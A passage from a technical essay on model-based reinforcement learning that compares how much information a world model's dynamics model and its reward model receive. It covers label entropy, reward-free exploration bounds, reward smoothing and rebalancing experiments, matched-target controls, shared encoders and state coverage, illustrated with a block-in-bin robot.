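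The audit counts departures from the default because a count of non-zero rewards is easy to inflate. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to every reward makes all of them non-zero without making the task any easier to learn. If the robot got 1 for an ordinary step and 2 for a success, the number of non-zero labels would rise from 1,000 to 1,000,000, but there would still be 1,000 departures from the default, and the entropy would still be 0.0114 bits.

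Entropy is only an upper limit on what a model can learn from a label, because label errors also increase entropy. Suppose a faulty camera flips 1% of the reward labels at random. About 1.1% of the labels are now 1, and the entropy rises almost eightfold, to 0.087 bits. But 0.081 of those bits come from the random flips, and the information about the true reward has fallen from 0.0114 bits to 0.0064. An audit should therefore include a hand check of some labels, especially the positive ones, since about ten in eleven of those would be false in this example.

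For the value function, it makes more sense to count whole attempts than individual targets. All its evidence of success comes from the same 1,000 events. Nearly all its bootstrapped targets differ from 0 once training is under way, but they consist largely of the function's own estimates. If the million transitions come from 10,000 attempts, of which 1,000 succeed, the record of which attempts succeeded contains 10,000 × h(0.1), or about 4,700 bits. Most of the other bits in the reward labels record when each success happened.

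Arumugam and colleagues propose a stricter measure of supervision, how much information an agent's actions give about its return once the state is known. If an untrained robot never gets a block into the bin, its return is always 0, so the measure is also 0 no matter how many transitions the robot collects.

### The information in a next state

Suppose the robot's sensors record each of the nine numbers in the state as one of 256 values, which takes 8 bits. Each next state then takes 72 bits, and a million of them take 72 million. This figure isn't fairly comparable to the reward's 11,400 bits, because only the reward count leaves out what is predictable. The million binary rewards would take one bit each, or a million bits in total, if they were counted the same way as the next states.

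Much of the next state is predictable. Two of the nine numbers give the position of the bin, which doesn't move during an attempt. The three for the block stay the same while it lies on the table and follow the gripper while the gripper holds it. The gripper mostly goes where the command sends it. The dynamics model has to learn these rules, but they are simple enough that a small part of the data suffices and later transitions add nothing new. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) applies a similar principle to agents that have to act on few bits of information. The agent predicts its next internal representation from earlier ones, so it needs fewer bits.

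The researcher can estimate how much remains by fitting a simple predictor and looking at its errors. If the errors are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, and the sensor's steps have width Δ, each error takes about log₂(4.13σ/Δ) bits to encode, or about 2 bits when σ equals Δ. If only the gripper's three coordinates have errors of this size, the next state contains about 6 bits instead of 72.

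Consecutive frames also resemble one another. A robot that carries a block across the table for 30 steps is in nearly the same situation 30 times. If consecutive values have correlation ρ, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, then the average of n values is about as precise as the average of n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent values. With ρ = 0.9, a million transitions give about the same precision as 53,000 independent ones. The reward count needs little correction for this, because most of its information comes from successes and each success belongs to a different attempt.

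| Stage of the count | Next states | Rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 72,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 72 |
| Without the predictable part | 6,000,000 bits | 11,400 bits | about 530 |
| Allowing for similar frames | 320,000 bits | 11,400 bits | about 28 |

Under these assumptions, the dynamics model still receives far more information than the reward model, but the final ratio is about one-twentieth of the ratio in the row above. Even a ratio of 28 may be too high, because some of the remaining 6 bits could be motor jitter, which no model can learn to predict.

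The next-state count also depends on sensor resolution. Halving the sensors' step size adds one bit per number to every transition, but once the steps are finer than the noise, the extra bits give the model no useful information. The researcher should choose the resolution in advance, for example the smallest difference that could change the robot's plan, and report how the count changes at a second resolution.

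### How much each model has to learn

The dynamics model may receive more information, but it often also has more to learn. In a finite problem with S states, any of them might follow a given state-action pair. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the dynamics model has S − 1 unknown numbers to learn for that pair. The reward model has only one, the mean reward. With 1,000 states and four actions, the dynamics model has 3,996,000 unknown numbers to learn and the reward model has 4,000.

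Learning more unknown numbers takes more samples. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, proves that the number of samples needed to learn a distribution over k outcomes grows as k/ε², plus a term for the desired confidence, where ε is the largest permitted error in the probability of any set of outcomes. With 1,000 possible next states, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, 100,000 samples per state-action pair are enough. If the reward is either 0 or 1, its mean is a single probability, and about 740 samples are enough to learn it at the same ε and confidence.

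Having more numbers to learn can cancel out the dynamics model's advantage in bits. If all 1,000 next states are equally likely, each observed one contains about 10 bits, some 870 times as many as the rare reward, but the dynamics model also has 999 times as many numbers to learn. The two ratios are close only because of the values chosen for this example, but they show that receiving far more bits doesn't necessarily give the dynamics model more supervision for each number it must learn. In a deterministic problem, the extra numbers don't require extra visits, because one visit to a state-action pair reveals both its next state and its reward.

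A planner may not need all the transition probabilities. To choose an action for one reward function, it needs only the average value of the states that the action leads to, and errors in the separate probabilities can cancel out in that average. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, studied a learner with a simulator that samples a next state for any state-action pair. If the reward is known, the learner can find a near-optimal policy from a number of samples that grows with S times A, which can be too few to estimate the transition probabilities with any meaningful accuracy. If the reward is unknown but fixed, learning it exactly takes one more sample per pair.

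### Exploring before the reward is known

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study an agent that has to learn the dynamics before it knows the reward. The agent first explores for some number of episodes, each H steps long, without seeing any reward. It is then given an arbitrary reward function and has to compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best, using only the data it has collected. For an environment with S states and A actions, Jin and colleagues found an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows as S²A/ε², multiplied by a power of H. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this growth in S, A and ε, apart from logarithmic factors. With one reward known from the start, the number grows only as SA/ε².

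In their proof, the extra factor of S comes from states where every action leads to one of many end states, all with almost the same probability. Whoever chooses the reward later can place it on just those end states that one action reaches slightly more often than the other actions do. To be ready for every such choice, the agent has to know each action's whole distribution over end states, which takes about S/ε² samples per action. The full problem contains on the order of S such states, each with A actions, which gives S²A/ε². If the agent had known the reward in advance, it would have needed only the average reward of each action.

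The agent needs the extra episodes because it must prepare for every possible reward, not because it explores without one. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that also explores without seeing rewards but afterwards faces only a limited set of them, chosen independently of its data. The set can be large, as long as its size is at most polynomial in S, A and H. The number of episodes then grows with SA again, provided ε is small enough.

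Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled how the number of episodes for an arbitrary reward depends on H when the transition probabilities may change from step to step. They proved that at least the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes are necessary, which matches the best existing algorithm up to logarithmic factors. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the leading terms are now these:

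| Reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One reward, known in advance | SAH³/ε² |
| A limited set of fixed rewards, revealed afterwards | SAH³/ε² |
| Any reward, revealed afterwards | S²AH³/ε² |

Ridel and Cohen also extended the result for a limited set of rewards to more realistic values of ε. Li and colleagues' bound has a second term, which is larger than the first unless ε is tiny. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, ε would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, again ignoring constants and logarithms. In the new bound, it has to be below 0.001.

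All these results treat the states as unrelated entries in a table, but a robot arm's behaviour in one position is good evidence of how it will behave a centimetre away. The simplest theory that allows for such similarities assumes that the transition probabilities and the rewards are both linear functions of the same d features, which the agent knows in advance. Under this assumption, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, found an algorithm that prepares for any linear reward in about d²H⁵/ε² episodes. They also proved that a single known reward can require d²H²/ε² episodes. Neither figure depends on the number of states, and the two differ only by a factor of about H³.

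A table of states is a linear problem with d = SA, but it isn't among the hardest linear problems of that size, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier ones. The linear result does need strong assumptions, though. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, kept only the assumption that the long-run value of each action under the best policy is linear in the features. They proved that the number of episodes needed to prepare for any reward is then exponential, even in deterministic problems, where each action has a fixed result. A polynomial number is enough in deterministic problems if the agent knows the reward from the start or can query a simulator at any state.

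### Comparing supply with need

These theorems concern how many episodes an agent needs to find a good policy when it can choose where to explore, so they don't directly predict how well a dynamics or reward model trained on a fixed dataset will perform. They do suggest that a dynamics model may need about as many samples per state-action pair as the reward model to support planning for one reward, but S times as many to get every transition probability right. A test that scores the full distribution over next states is therefore harder for the dynamics model than planning for one reward.

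Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward typically adds little to the data that reinforcement learning needs, because an agent that explores thoroughly visits every important state-action pair often enough to learn its reward along the way. This holds only if the agent sees a reward on every visit. If it sees one on only 0.2% of visits, it needs 500 times as many visits to collect the same number of labels. Before citing the theory as evidence that rewards are easy to learn, a researcher should check how many labels the audit found missing.

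The audit can most firmly establish that a model has too little information. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* compares two ways of learning a relation, meaning a rule for which answers are right. An agent that only gets rewards for its answers needs about as many bits of information from those rewards as there are in the shortest program that describes the relation. Since early rewards are mostly 0, n of them contain much less than n bits, and learning often takes far more steps than the program has bits. An agent that sees examples of correct answers usually learns more than one bit from each. So unless a model starts with some knowledge of the rule, it cannot learn the rule from labels that contain fewer bits than the rule itself.

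For the robot this minimum is low. If the bin never moves, the robot is rewarded when the block lands inside a certain rectangle on the table. Describing the rectangle takes four numbers of 8 bits each, or 32 bits. At 0.0114 bits per label, about 2,800 labels contain that much information, and around three of them would be successes. The dataset's reward labels contain roughly 350 times as much. The dynamics model receives more information than the reward model, but the reward model still receives more than enough to specify a rule this simple. A reward that depended on a person's detailed preferences about thousands of household objects could easily need more than the 11,400 bits in these labels.

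The audit can't establish that a model has enough information, because the bits it counts may concern the wrong situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot saw rewards only in the half of a room without cacti. It then watered the cacti in the other half, losing a point each time. More labels from the first half would have raised the count without giving the robot any information about cacti. The audit can also underestimate a model's information, because a reward layer on top of a trained language model gets much of its information about the rule from the language model's training text, which the audit didn't count.

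## Equalising the density of dynamics and reward labels

Suppose the block lands in the bin on step 50, but the reward model predicts the reward of 1 on step 51. The prediction is off by 1 on both steps, so the total squared error is 2. A model that predicts 0 throughout is off by 1 only on step 50, for a total of 1. Training therefore favours leaving out a rare reward over predicting it at slightly the wrong time.

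A model can do a little better by spreading its prediction over several steps. If the reward can be narrowed down only to one of ten equally likely steps, the best prediction is 0.1 on each. The squared error is then 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, which is a skill of only 0.1. The dynamics model rarely has this problem because the block moves only a little per step, so a prediction that is one step late is only slightly wrong.

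### The DreamSmooth experiments

Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, came closest to an experiment on reward density. They compared DreamerV3's predicted rewards with the real ones on four tasks that have rare rewards:

- In RoboDesk, a robot arm pushes one block into a bin, pushes another off the table and presses a button, in that order. Each completed step earns 300, on top of frequent rewards that typically range from 0 to 10.
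- In Hand, a robot hand turns a cube to a series of orientations and earns 300 for each.
- In Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them in a truck.
- In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the player earns 1 for the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting water.

DreamerV3's reward predictor missed many of the rare rewards, including most of those in Crafter. The agents' failures matched these misses. The RoboDesk predictor didn't reliably detect the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first. The Earthmoving agent often dropped its rocks outside the truck. Some of these rewards were ambiguous as well as rare, because the camera didn't show the moment of contact. But the predictor also missed rewards in Crafter, which Lee and colleagues describe as deterministic and fully observable.

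To fix this, they spread each reward over neighbouring steps before training, keeping the total the same. If a reward of 1 becomes 1/9 on each of nine steps, a prediction that is one step late is wrong by 1/9 on two steps, for a squared error of about 0.02. Predicting 0 throughout gives a squared error of 9 × (1/9)², or about 0.11, so leaving the reward out is now worse than predicting it one step late.

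With smoothing, DreamerV3 predicted rewards more accurately for 15 of 19 Crafter achievements. (Neither version of the agent ever reached the other three.) A prediction counted as correct if it exceeded half the target at the exact step. This measure ignores false alarms, and smoothing made the target easier to hit, so the result doesn't prove that the smoothed model had learned more about what earns a reward. However, agents trained with smoothing learned RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving much better. On two standard benchmarks where rewards were easy to predict, smoothing made little difference.

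Lee and colleagues also tested other explanations on RoboDesk:

| Change to DreamerV3 | Effect on learning the task |
|---|---|
| Drawing a sequence with a rare reward half the time | Better than the baseline, but slower than smoothing |
| Enlarging the reward predictor from 4 layers of 768 units to as many as 6 layers of 1,280 | Negligible |
| Training the reward predictor on squared error | Rewards remained hard to predict |
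| Training it on absolute error | Significantly worse |
| Smoothing, with any of three losses | Better |

The failure of absolute error makes sense, since the median minimizes it, and the median of a rare reward is 0. DreamerV3's reward predictor gives probabilities to a range of possible rewards instead of using squared error. It outputs the average of those rewards weighted by probability, which is still low when the model can't predict exactly when the reward will come.

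Better reward prediction didn't always produce a better agent. In Crafter, symmetric smoothing improved the hit rate but made the agent worse at the game. Lee and colleagues suspected false positives, because a symmetric window requires the model to predict part of a reward before the rewarded event happens, and they tested this with one-sided windows. The agent did best when each reward was spread only over later steps, worse with the symmetric window, and worst when each reward was spread only over earlier steps. The models trained to predict rewards early also predicted more rewards that never came.

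The oversampling result suggests that low density partly explains why reward models miss rare rewards, and the further gain from smoothing suggests that exact timing also contributes. How much each contributes is uncertain, because the test used three random seeds and measured task performance rather than reward skill. Oversampling also gave the encoder and the dynamics predictor more training on the rewarded sequences. It may also have raised the density less than it seems. If rewards come once in 1,000 steps and each training sequence has 64 steps, drawing a rewarded sequence half the time raises the share of rewarded steps to only about one in 120.

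All these results come from episodes in the environments where the agents trained. They help explain why a reward model may have low skill on familiar data, but the component gap measures how much skill it loses elsewhere. Denser labels could even widen the gap. Suppose they raise a reward model's skill from 0.2 to 0.8 on familiar data and from 0 to 0.4 off-distribution. The model improves in both settings, but its drop in skill doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

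### Making the reward labels denser

Oversampling, class weighting and smoothing all reuse the rewards already in the dataset. They can keep a model from ignoring the robot's 1,000 successes, but they add no information about the reward and no successes in new places.

Oversampling dates back to at least 2016, when *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* described an agent that learned to predict the next reward from a sample in which half the examples had non-zero rewards. The agent used this predictor only to improve its internal features, so errors in the predicted frequencies didn't matter much.

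Oversampling successes matters when comparing the models' skill, because it distorts the base rate. If successes make up one in 1,000 transitions and the researcher raises them to one in two, the odds of success in the training data rise by a factor of 999. In a situation where the block goes in 1% of the time, the true odds are 1 to 99, but the model learns odds of 999 to 99 and predicts a success with 91% probability. The researcher can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by 999, and should measure skill on test data with the natural frequency of rewards.

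Several recent world models balance their reward data. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained robot policies inside a video-generating world model, with a separate reward model that judges whether a short clip shows a completed task. The final clip of a successful attempt is a positive example. Negative examples come from earlier in successful attempts and from anywhere in failed ones. Each training batch has equal numbers of both. This distorts the base rate of successes, but *WMPO* chose the probability threshold for declaring a success on validation data, which can compensate. The reward model's F1 score, which combines the share of its declared successes that are real with the share of real successes that it finds, was above 0.95 on every task. F1 falls when successes become rarer, even if the error rates stay the same, so a lower score in a new situation wouldn't by itself show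 worse generalization.

Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, used weights instead. Their agent plays a game in which it must carry a message while avoiding an enemy. They grouped episodes by total reward and multiplied the reward-prediction and continuation losses in each group by √(N/n), where N is the number of stored episodes and n is the number in that group. This balances the groups only partially. If 1% of episodes are wins, each win has a weight of 10, and wins make up about 9% of the total weight. The rare class also changes during training, from wins at first to lost episodes once the agent wins often. A researcher who balances the classes only at the start may therefore end up with the opposite imbalance.

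Weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights influence a deep network early in training, but that this influence fades if the network can separate the classes in its training data. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization partly restored it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) describes the same pattern in networks that distinguish cats from dogs. Early on, the share of images labelled as dogs followed the weights, but after many epochs networks with different weights gave much the same answers. With squared error, this happens because a model that fits every training label exactly has zero loss, and multiplying that loss by ten changes nothing. An experimenter who relies on weighting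 should therefore check that it still affects the reward model's predictions at the end of training.

The experimenter can add information only by adding labels. For example, a simulator could label every transition with the distance from the block to the bin. The reward model would then receive a million informative labels, but it would be learning a different function. Smoothing also changes the function, though to a lesser degree. Lee and colleagues proved that spreading rewards only over later steps leaves the best policy unchanged if the state includes the history, but the model then has to predict a reward that depends on what happened several steps earlier.

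Progress labels change the function more. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) trained a reward model to rate a robot's progress from 0 to 10. States before a success got levels from 1 to 9 according to how soon the success came, and the examples were rebalanced across levels. Every state in a failed attempt got 0. The same state, such as a gripper holding a block halfway to the bin, could therefore be labelled 5 in one attempt and 0 in another, depending on what the robot did later. Such a label resembles a value more than an immediate reward, since it depends on the policy. The robot policy learned faster at first with the progress model than with a simple success detector, but its final performance was similar. *WoVR* used the simple detector in its main experiments, partly because the progress model made generating experience about three times slower.

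A driving experiment shows how badly an agent trained on dense rewards can generalize. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, trained DreamerV3-style agents to overtake a slower car in a simulator. One agent received a dense reward built from progress, speed, lane position and collisions, and another received 1 for a successful overtake and 0 otherwise. They judged both by the rate of successful overtakes:

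| Training reward | Success on training routes | Success on new routes |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.29% | 0.23% |
| Sparse | 0% | 0% |

Dense labels made the task learnable, but the agent's success hardly transferred to the new routes, so dense rewards don't guarantee good generalization. Success rates alone can't show whether the reward model, the dynamics model or the policy failed on those routes.

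Khanzada and Kwon also tried *hindsight relabelling*, which creates successes by changing the goal. For instance, if a robot drops a block beside the bin, the researcher stores a copy of the attempt with that spot as the target. On a lane-following task, this raised the sparse agent's success from 0% to 66% on training routes and from 1% to 46% on new ones, but it achieved almost nothing on overtaking. The method keeps the rule "reach the goal" but changes which goals the data contain, so a gain in generalization could come from wider coverage of goals rather than from denser reward labels.

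### Making the dynamics labels scarcer

The alternative is to remove labels from the dynamics model's training data. This makes both models worse than they need to be in practice, but it leaves the reward function unchanged, so it is the cleaner method for the controlled question.

The researcher first has to decide what counts as equal. Matching the information in the robot's million reward labels would leave the dynamics model with about 1,900 widely spaced transitions, assuming about 6 unpredictable bits per next state. Matching the number of informative events would leave it with 1,000. Since neither choice is obviously right, it is better to train the dynamics model on several amounts, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 transitions, and plot the drop in its skill against the amount. If the drop grows to match the reward model's as transitions become scarcer, density can explain the gap.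 If it stays much smaller even at 1,000 transitions, some other difference must contribute to the gap.

When a dynamics model trains on sequences, it can still learn from a next state whose label the researcher has removed, because that state is also the current state of the following transition. An encoder that learns to reconstruct every image also learns from these states. The safest approach is to give the dynamics model isolated transitions and keep the rest of the data from every part of its network.

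Dreamer 4 offers a partial version of this experiment. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but supplied the player's actions for only part of that time. They then compared 16-step predictions with real video on two measures of image similarity, PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy, and SSIM, which measures similarity of structure. In these results 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% that of a model trained with all of them:

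| Video with actions | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |

With actions for about 4% of the video, the model got most of the benefit of having actions for all of it. The labelled hours were the first in the dataset and contained fewer worlds and players than a random selection would have.

In another test, they supplied actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape. The model still followed actions in the Nether and the End, two regions with very different scenery, achieving 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM. This is good evidence that what a model learns about actions can generalize from few labels. It is much weaker evidence that dynamics models need few labels in general, because actions are inputs to a dynamics model and its target is the next frame. The model had those target frames for all 2,541 hours, including video of the Nether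 and the End. A model trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions in the Nether. Even 10 hours of action labels amount to 720,000 frames, far more than the robot's 1,000 successes.

A fair comparison would give a reward model the same advantages as the dynamics model. The researcher could train an encoder on video of all three regions, supply reward labels only in the Overworld, and test reward predictions in the other two regions. If these predictions also transferred well, unlabelled video would be a likely reason for the dynamics model's success.

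### The matched-target control

Adding or removing labels still leaves a comparison between two models that predict different kinds of things. A stricter control keeps the network and the data fixed and varies only the target. For the robot, the researcher could add a tray to the table, the same size as the bin, that earns nothing. This gives four targets:

| | Earns reward | Earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
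| Dense | Distance from block to bin | Distance from block to tray |
| Rare | Block lands in bin | Block lands in tray |

The researcher trains a separate copy of the same network on each target, then moves both the bin and the tray and measures how much skill each copy loses. Suppose these are the results:

| Target | Familiar skill | Skill after the move | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to bin | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
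| Distance to tray | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Lands in bin | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Lands in tray | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The average drop in skill is 0.335 for the rare targets and 0.09 for the dense ones, a difference of 0.245. It is 0.225 for the targets connected with reward and 0.20 for the others, a difference of 0.025. Nearly all the loss would then be associated with rarity and very little with reward. If the two bin targets had lost much more skill than the two tray targets, the result would support the opposite conclusion.

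The rare events have to match in more than frequency. The dataset should contain as many drops in the bin as in the tray, spread over similar numbers of attempts and positions, and the two containers should be equally easy to see. Otherwise, a difference in results between them may only reflect which is easier to recognize. Using several unrewarded events, such as the block tipping over or touching a marked line, makes the result depend less on the choice of any one event.

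One objection is that this control is bound to show no effect of reward. The network is trained on a column of numbers, with no information about which column is the robot's reward. If the bin and the tray match in every respect, the two copies must generalize equally well, apart from chance.

This is true for data from a robot that moves at random or follows a script, but a robot that seeks reward produces different data. It repeatedly carries blocks to the bin by similar routes and has no reason to go near the tray, and each attempt ends as soon as it succeeds. The researcher can therefore run the control twice, on neutral data and on the trained agent's own data. An effect of reward that appears only in the second run comes from how the agent collects experience. To check this, the researcher can train another robot that earns its reward at the tray and see whether the disadvantage moves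 with the reward.

The objection also narrows the claim about learned objectives. If a network learns a reward label the same way it learns any other number, objectives can generalize worse only because of the rewards people choose or the data that agents collect in pursuing them. For example, people's preferences may be more complicated than the rule for a block in a bin. To test that, a researcher needs unrewarded targets of similar complexity, which are much harder to construct than a tray.

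### When the models share an encoder

Giving the two models the same number of labels doesn't give them equal supervision if they share an encoder. Training the dynamics model to predict images may teach the encoder to represent the positions of the block and the bin, so that the reward model needs only a few labels to learn when the block is in the bin. Much of the reward model's success would then come from data counted as dynamics labels.

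*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu et al., 2023) studied this interaction in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. The reward loss was about a hundredth the size of the image loss, because an image contains thousands of numbers and a reward is only one. Raising the weight of the reward loss from 1 to 10 or 100 considerably improved how quickly the agents learned three robot tasks. Training on rewards without the image loss worked poorly, so the reward labels alone weren't enough to learn good features.

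Training on rewards can also affect how a model learns dynamics. Ma and colleagues trained agents on a fixed dataset in which a robot arm pulls a lever. With the default reward weight, the model learned to associate the lever's motion with the arm's, so it predicted both the lever and the reward wrongly when the arm failed to lift the lever. A weight of 100 corrected these errors, and the model's internal codes became better at predicting the true state. An experimenter who raises the reward weight to equalize supervision may therefore also change how well the model predicts dynamics. However, Hansen and Wang found no significant change in their dynamics model when they also trained it on rewards.

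Putting a larger weight on the reward loss isn't equivalent to adding reward labels. The larger weight gives rewards more influence over the features in a shared network, but it would do very little in a separate reward network, because common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the loss.

Khanzada and Kwon give an example of how much features from other training can contribute. They froze the world model of their dense-reward driving agent, then trained a new agent on sparse rewards while pushing its internal codes and predictions towards those of the frozen model. The new agent never saw the dense rewards or copied the old agent's actions. It succeeded 92% of the time on the training routes for lane following, compared with 0% for an agent trained on the same sparse reward without the frozen model. Part of this difference probably came from the data, because an agent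 that starts to succeed also collects more examples of success.

A shared encoder can bias the component gap in either direction. It makes the reward model look better if the features from image prediction help it recognize rewards, and worse if the encoder leaves out a small detail that decides the reward, such as whether the block is on the rim or inside the bin.

To measure the effect, the researcher can train the same reward network on three kinds of input: the simulator's true state (the oracle state), codes from an encoder trained only on rewards, and codes from a frozen encoder trained only on images and dynamics. If the reward model's off-distribution skill is 0.5 with the dynamics-trained encoder and 0.1 with the reward-trained one, most of its ability to generalize depends on features it didn't learn from the reward labels. The oracle state is the best starting point for the controlled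 question, because neither model then needs an encoder. If the experiment has to use images, each model should have its own encoder, trained only on the labels the researcher has counted for that model.

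## Measuring and equalising state coverage

The robot's dynamics model and reward model learn from the same million transitions, but their coverage differs because their outputs depend on different inputs. While the gripper moves freely, its next position depends only on its current position and the command. If the table is divided into 100 cells and the robot has four commands, that makes 400 combinations, and a robot that wanders all over the table will soon have tried them all. The reward depends on where the block comes down and where the bin stands, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations. If the bin has only stood in five places, the data can include at most 500 of these, or 5%.

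Coverage can also be thin at the states where a function's output changes. The reward changes from 0 to 1 at the rim of the bin, so drops near the rim contain the most information about where the boundary lies. If one in 50 successful drops lands near the rim, the 1,000 successes include only 20 such drops. The dynamics model can have the same problem, because the block's motion changes abruptly when the gripper touches it, and contact will be rare in the data if the robot spends most of its time moving through empty air.

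The value function needs the widest coverage of the three because how soon the robot will succeed depends on the positions of the gripper, the block and the bin together. Those positions form a million combinations of cells.

### Marginal and joint support

The *support* of a dataset is the set of values that occur in it. *Marginal support* is the set of values each factor takes on its own, and *joint support* is the set of combinations that occur together. Suppose the bin was on the left in half of the robot's attempts and on the right in the other half, and the robot always carried the block to the bin. The marginal support then includes both sides for the bin and both sides for the block. But the block was never put down on the left while the bin was on the right, so that combination is outside the joint support, and the reward model has no data on its reward.

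Covering every combination of every factor is impossible for most robots, but it may not be necessary. *AnyGoal* proves this for a favourable case. Suppose each of the K parts of the next state depends on only a few inputs. Suppose also that the model has learned each of these dependencies with an error of at most ε₁, …, ε_K on the inputs in its training data. If a test situation is new as a whole but contains no new combination of the few inputs that matter to any one part, the total error is at most

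√(ε₁² + … + ε_K²)

The model must have seen similar values of the relevant inputs in training during the same type of interaction, such as free motion, contact or grasping, and it must recognize which type applies. The result also assumes that the model relies on the relevant inputs. A network that receives all nine numbers of the robot's state may instead rely on others that happened to correlate with the relevant ones in training.

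*Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics* (2026) trained one world model for several walking and wheeled robots, then retrained it without the data from one of them. The error in predicted depth images for the missing robot rose by only 2.5% in one case and 1.6% in another. A second error measure rose by 10% for a robot called H1, whose camera sits about 1.5 metres up, a height that the remaining data seldom included. The model could therefore predict well for a robot missing from its training data, as long as the data covered that robot's camera height.

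### Dynamics models that ignore the action

An expert robot takes much the same action every time it reaches a given state. If T is the true dynamics and π(s) is the action that the expert takes in state s, then the predictor

f(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

has zero error on the expert's data, even though it ignores a. It predicts whatever usually happens next. Suppose the robot always moved left after picking up the block. This model would then predict a move to the left even when a planner asks about a move to the right. The state and the command are both familiar, but their combination is new.

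*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) points out that the more a task's success depends on small changes in action, the less an expert's actions can vary. Demonstrations of precise tasks are therefore especially likely to cover only a narrow range of actions.

A researcher can look for the problem by holding the state fixed and changing the action. *AnyGoal* did this with LeWorldModel, substituting a fixed set of alternative actions and averaging the change in the model's internal representation. The model responded less to the action in regions where the goal had constrained the expert's behaviour. Low sensitivity doesn't prove a prediction is wrong, because some actions, such as pushing against a wall, have little effect.

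Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, avoided this ambiguity by comparing the predicted effect of changing an action with the true effect. To find the true effect, they ran a simulator twice from the same state, once with the original action and once with a slightly different one. Their measure divides the error in the predicted difference between the two outcomes by the size of the true difference, so a perfect model scores 0 and a model whose predictions don't depend on the action scores 1. The measure works only in simulation because it requires resetting to exactly the same state.

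They then retrained the dynamics model of an existing agent on 100,000 interactions, collected in three ways. The model trained on expert data predicted states accurately but was poor at predicting what altered actions would do. Adding random noise to the expert's actions improved those predictions by about 16% for pushing a cube and 48% for inserting a peg, while accuracy on states stayed similar. Data from a uniform grid over the workspace did worst on both measures. However, the test trajectories came from a trained agent, so much of the grid data probably covered parts of the workspace that they never visited.

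### Familiar factors in new combinations

*AnyGoal* tests whether dynamics models can handle new combinations of familiar factors. It gives the agent new goals in the environments of four common simulated tasks, which makes eight variants. In Push-T, for example, the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, while in the variant Avoid-T it must reach a corner without touching the block. The positions and actions are familiar, but experts at Push-T rarely combined them this way.

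Some of the models received the oracle state instead of images. The table covers one of these, a transformer trained only on the original tasks. Each value is the error for predictions five steps ahead, divided by the error on the original task.

| Variant | Contact with objects | Error ratio | Planning success, original → variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route: follow a new route between rooms | No | 0.05 | 100% → 100% |
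| Avoid-T: go around the block | No | 1.19 | 93% → 100% |
| Avoid-Peg: move around a box | No | 1.45 | 74% → 92% |
| Cube-Hop: move without touching the cube | No | 14 | 30% → 95% |
| Push-T Antigoal: push the block away from the target | Yes | 52 | 93% → 81% |
| Extract-Peg: pull a peg out instead of inserting it | Yes | 54 | 74% → 17% |
| Stack-T: place the block on the target the other way up | Yes | 476 | 93% → 71% |
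| Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges | Yes | 940 | 30% → 19% |

The model mostly generalised to new combinations in free space, but its errors with contact were often 10 to 1,000 times as large as on the original task. Contact increases the number of combinations the data have to cover. On the robot's table, the number rises from 400 to 40,000, because the next position of a block that the gripper might push depends on the gripper's cell, the block's cell and the command.

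The pattern has exceptions. Cube-Hop involves no contact, yet the errors of two oracle-state models rose 14-fold and 30-fold. A third model's errors fell on both cube variants, but its error on the original cube task had been about 930 times the transformer's. On Cube-Diagonal, the third model and the transformer had errors of about 0.03 and 0.05, so their very different ratios mostly reflect their errors on the original task.

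An error ratio also can't replace a skill score. The transformer's error on Cube-Diagonal rose from 0.000056 to about 0.053. If a trivial predictor had an error of 1 on both tasks, the skill would fall only from 0.9999 to 0.95. If the predictor's error were 0.1 on both, the skill would fall to 0.47.

Image-based models have an additional problem because familiar positions in a new combination can produce an unfamiliar image. LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 85% on Push-T to 27% on Avoid-T, whereas all three oracle-state models succeeded at least 99% of the time. The shift, though small for the dynamics, was evidently larger for the encoder.

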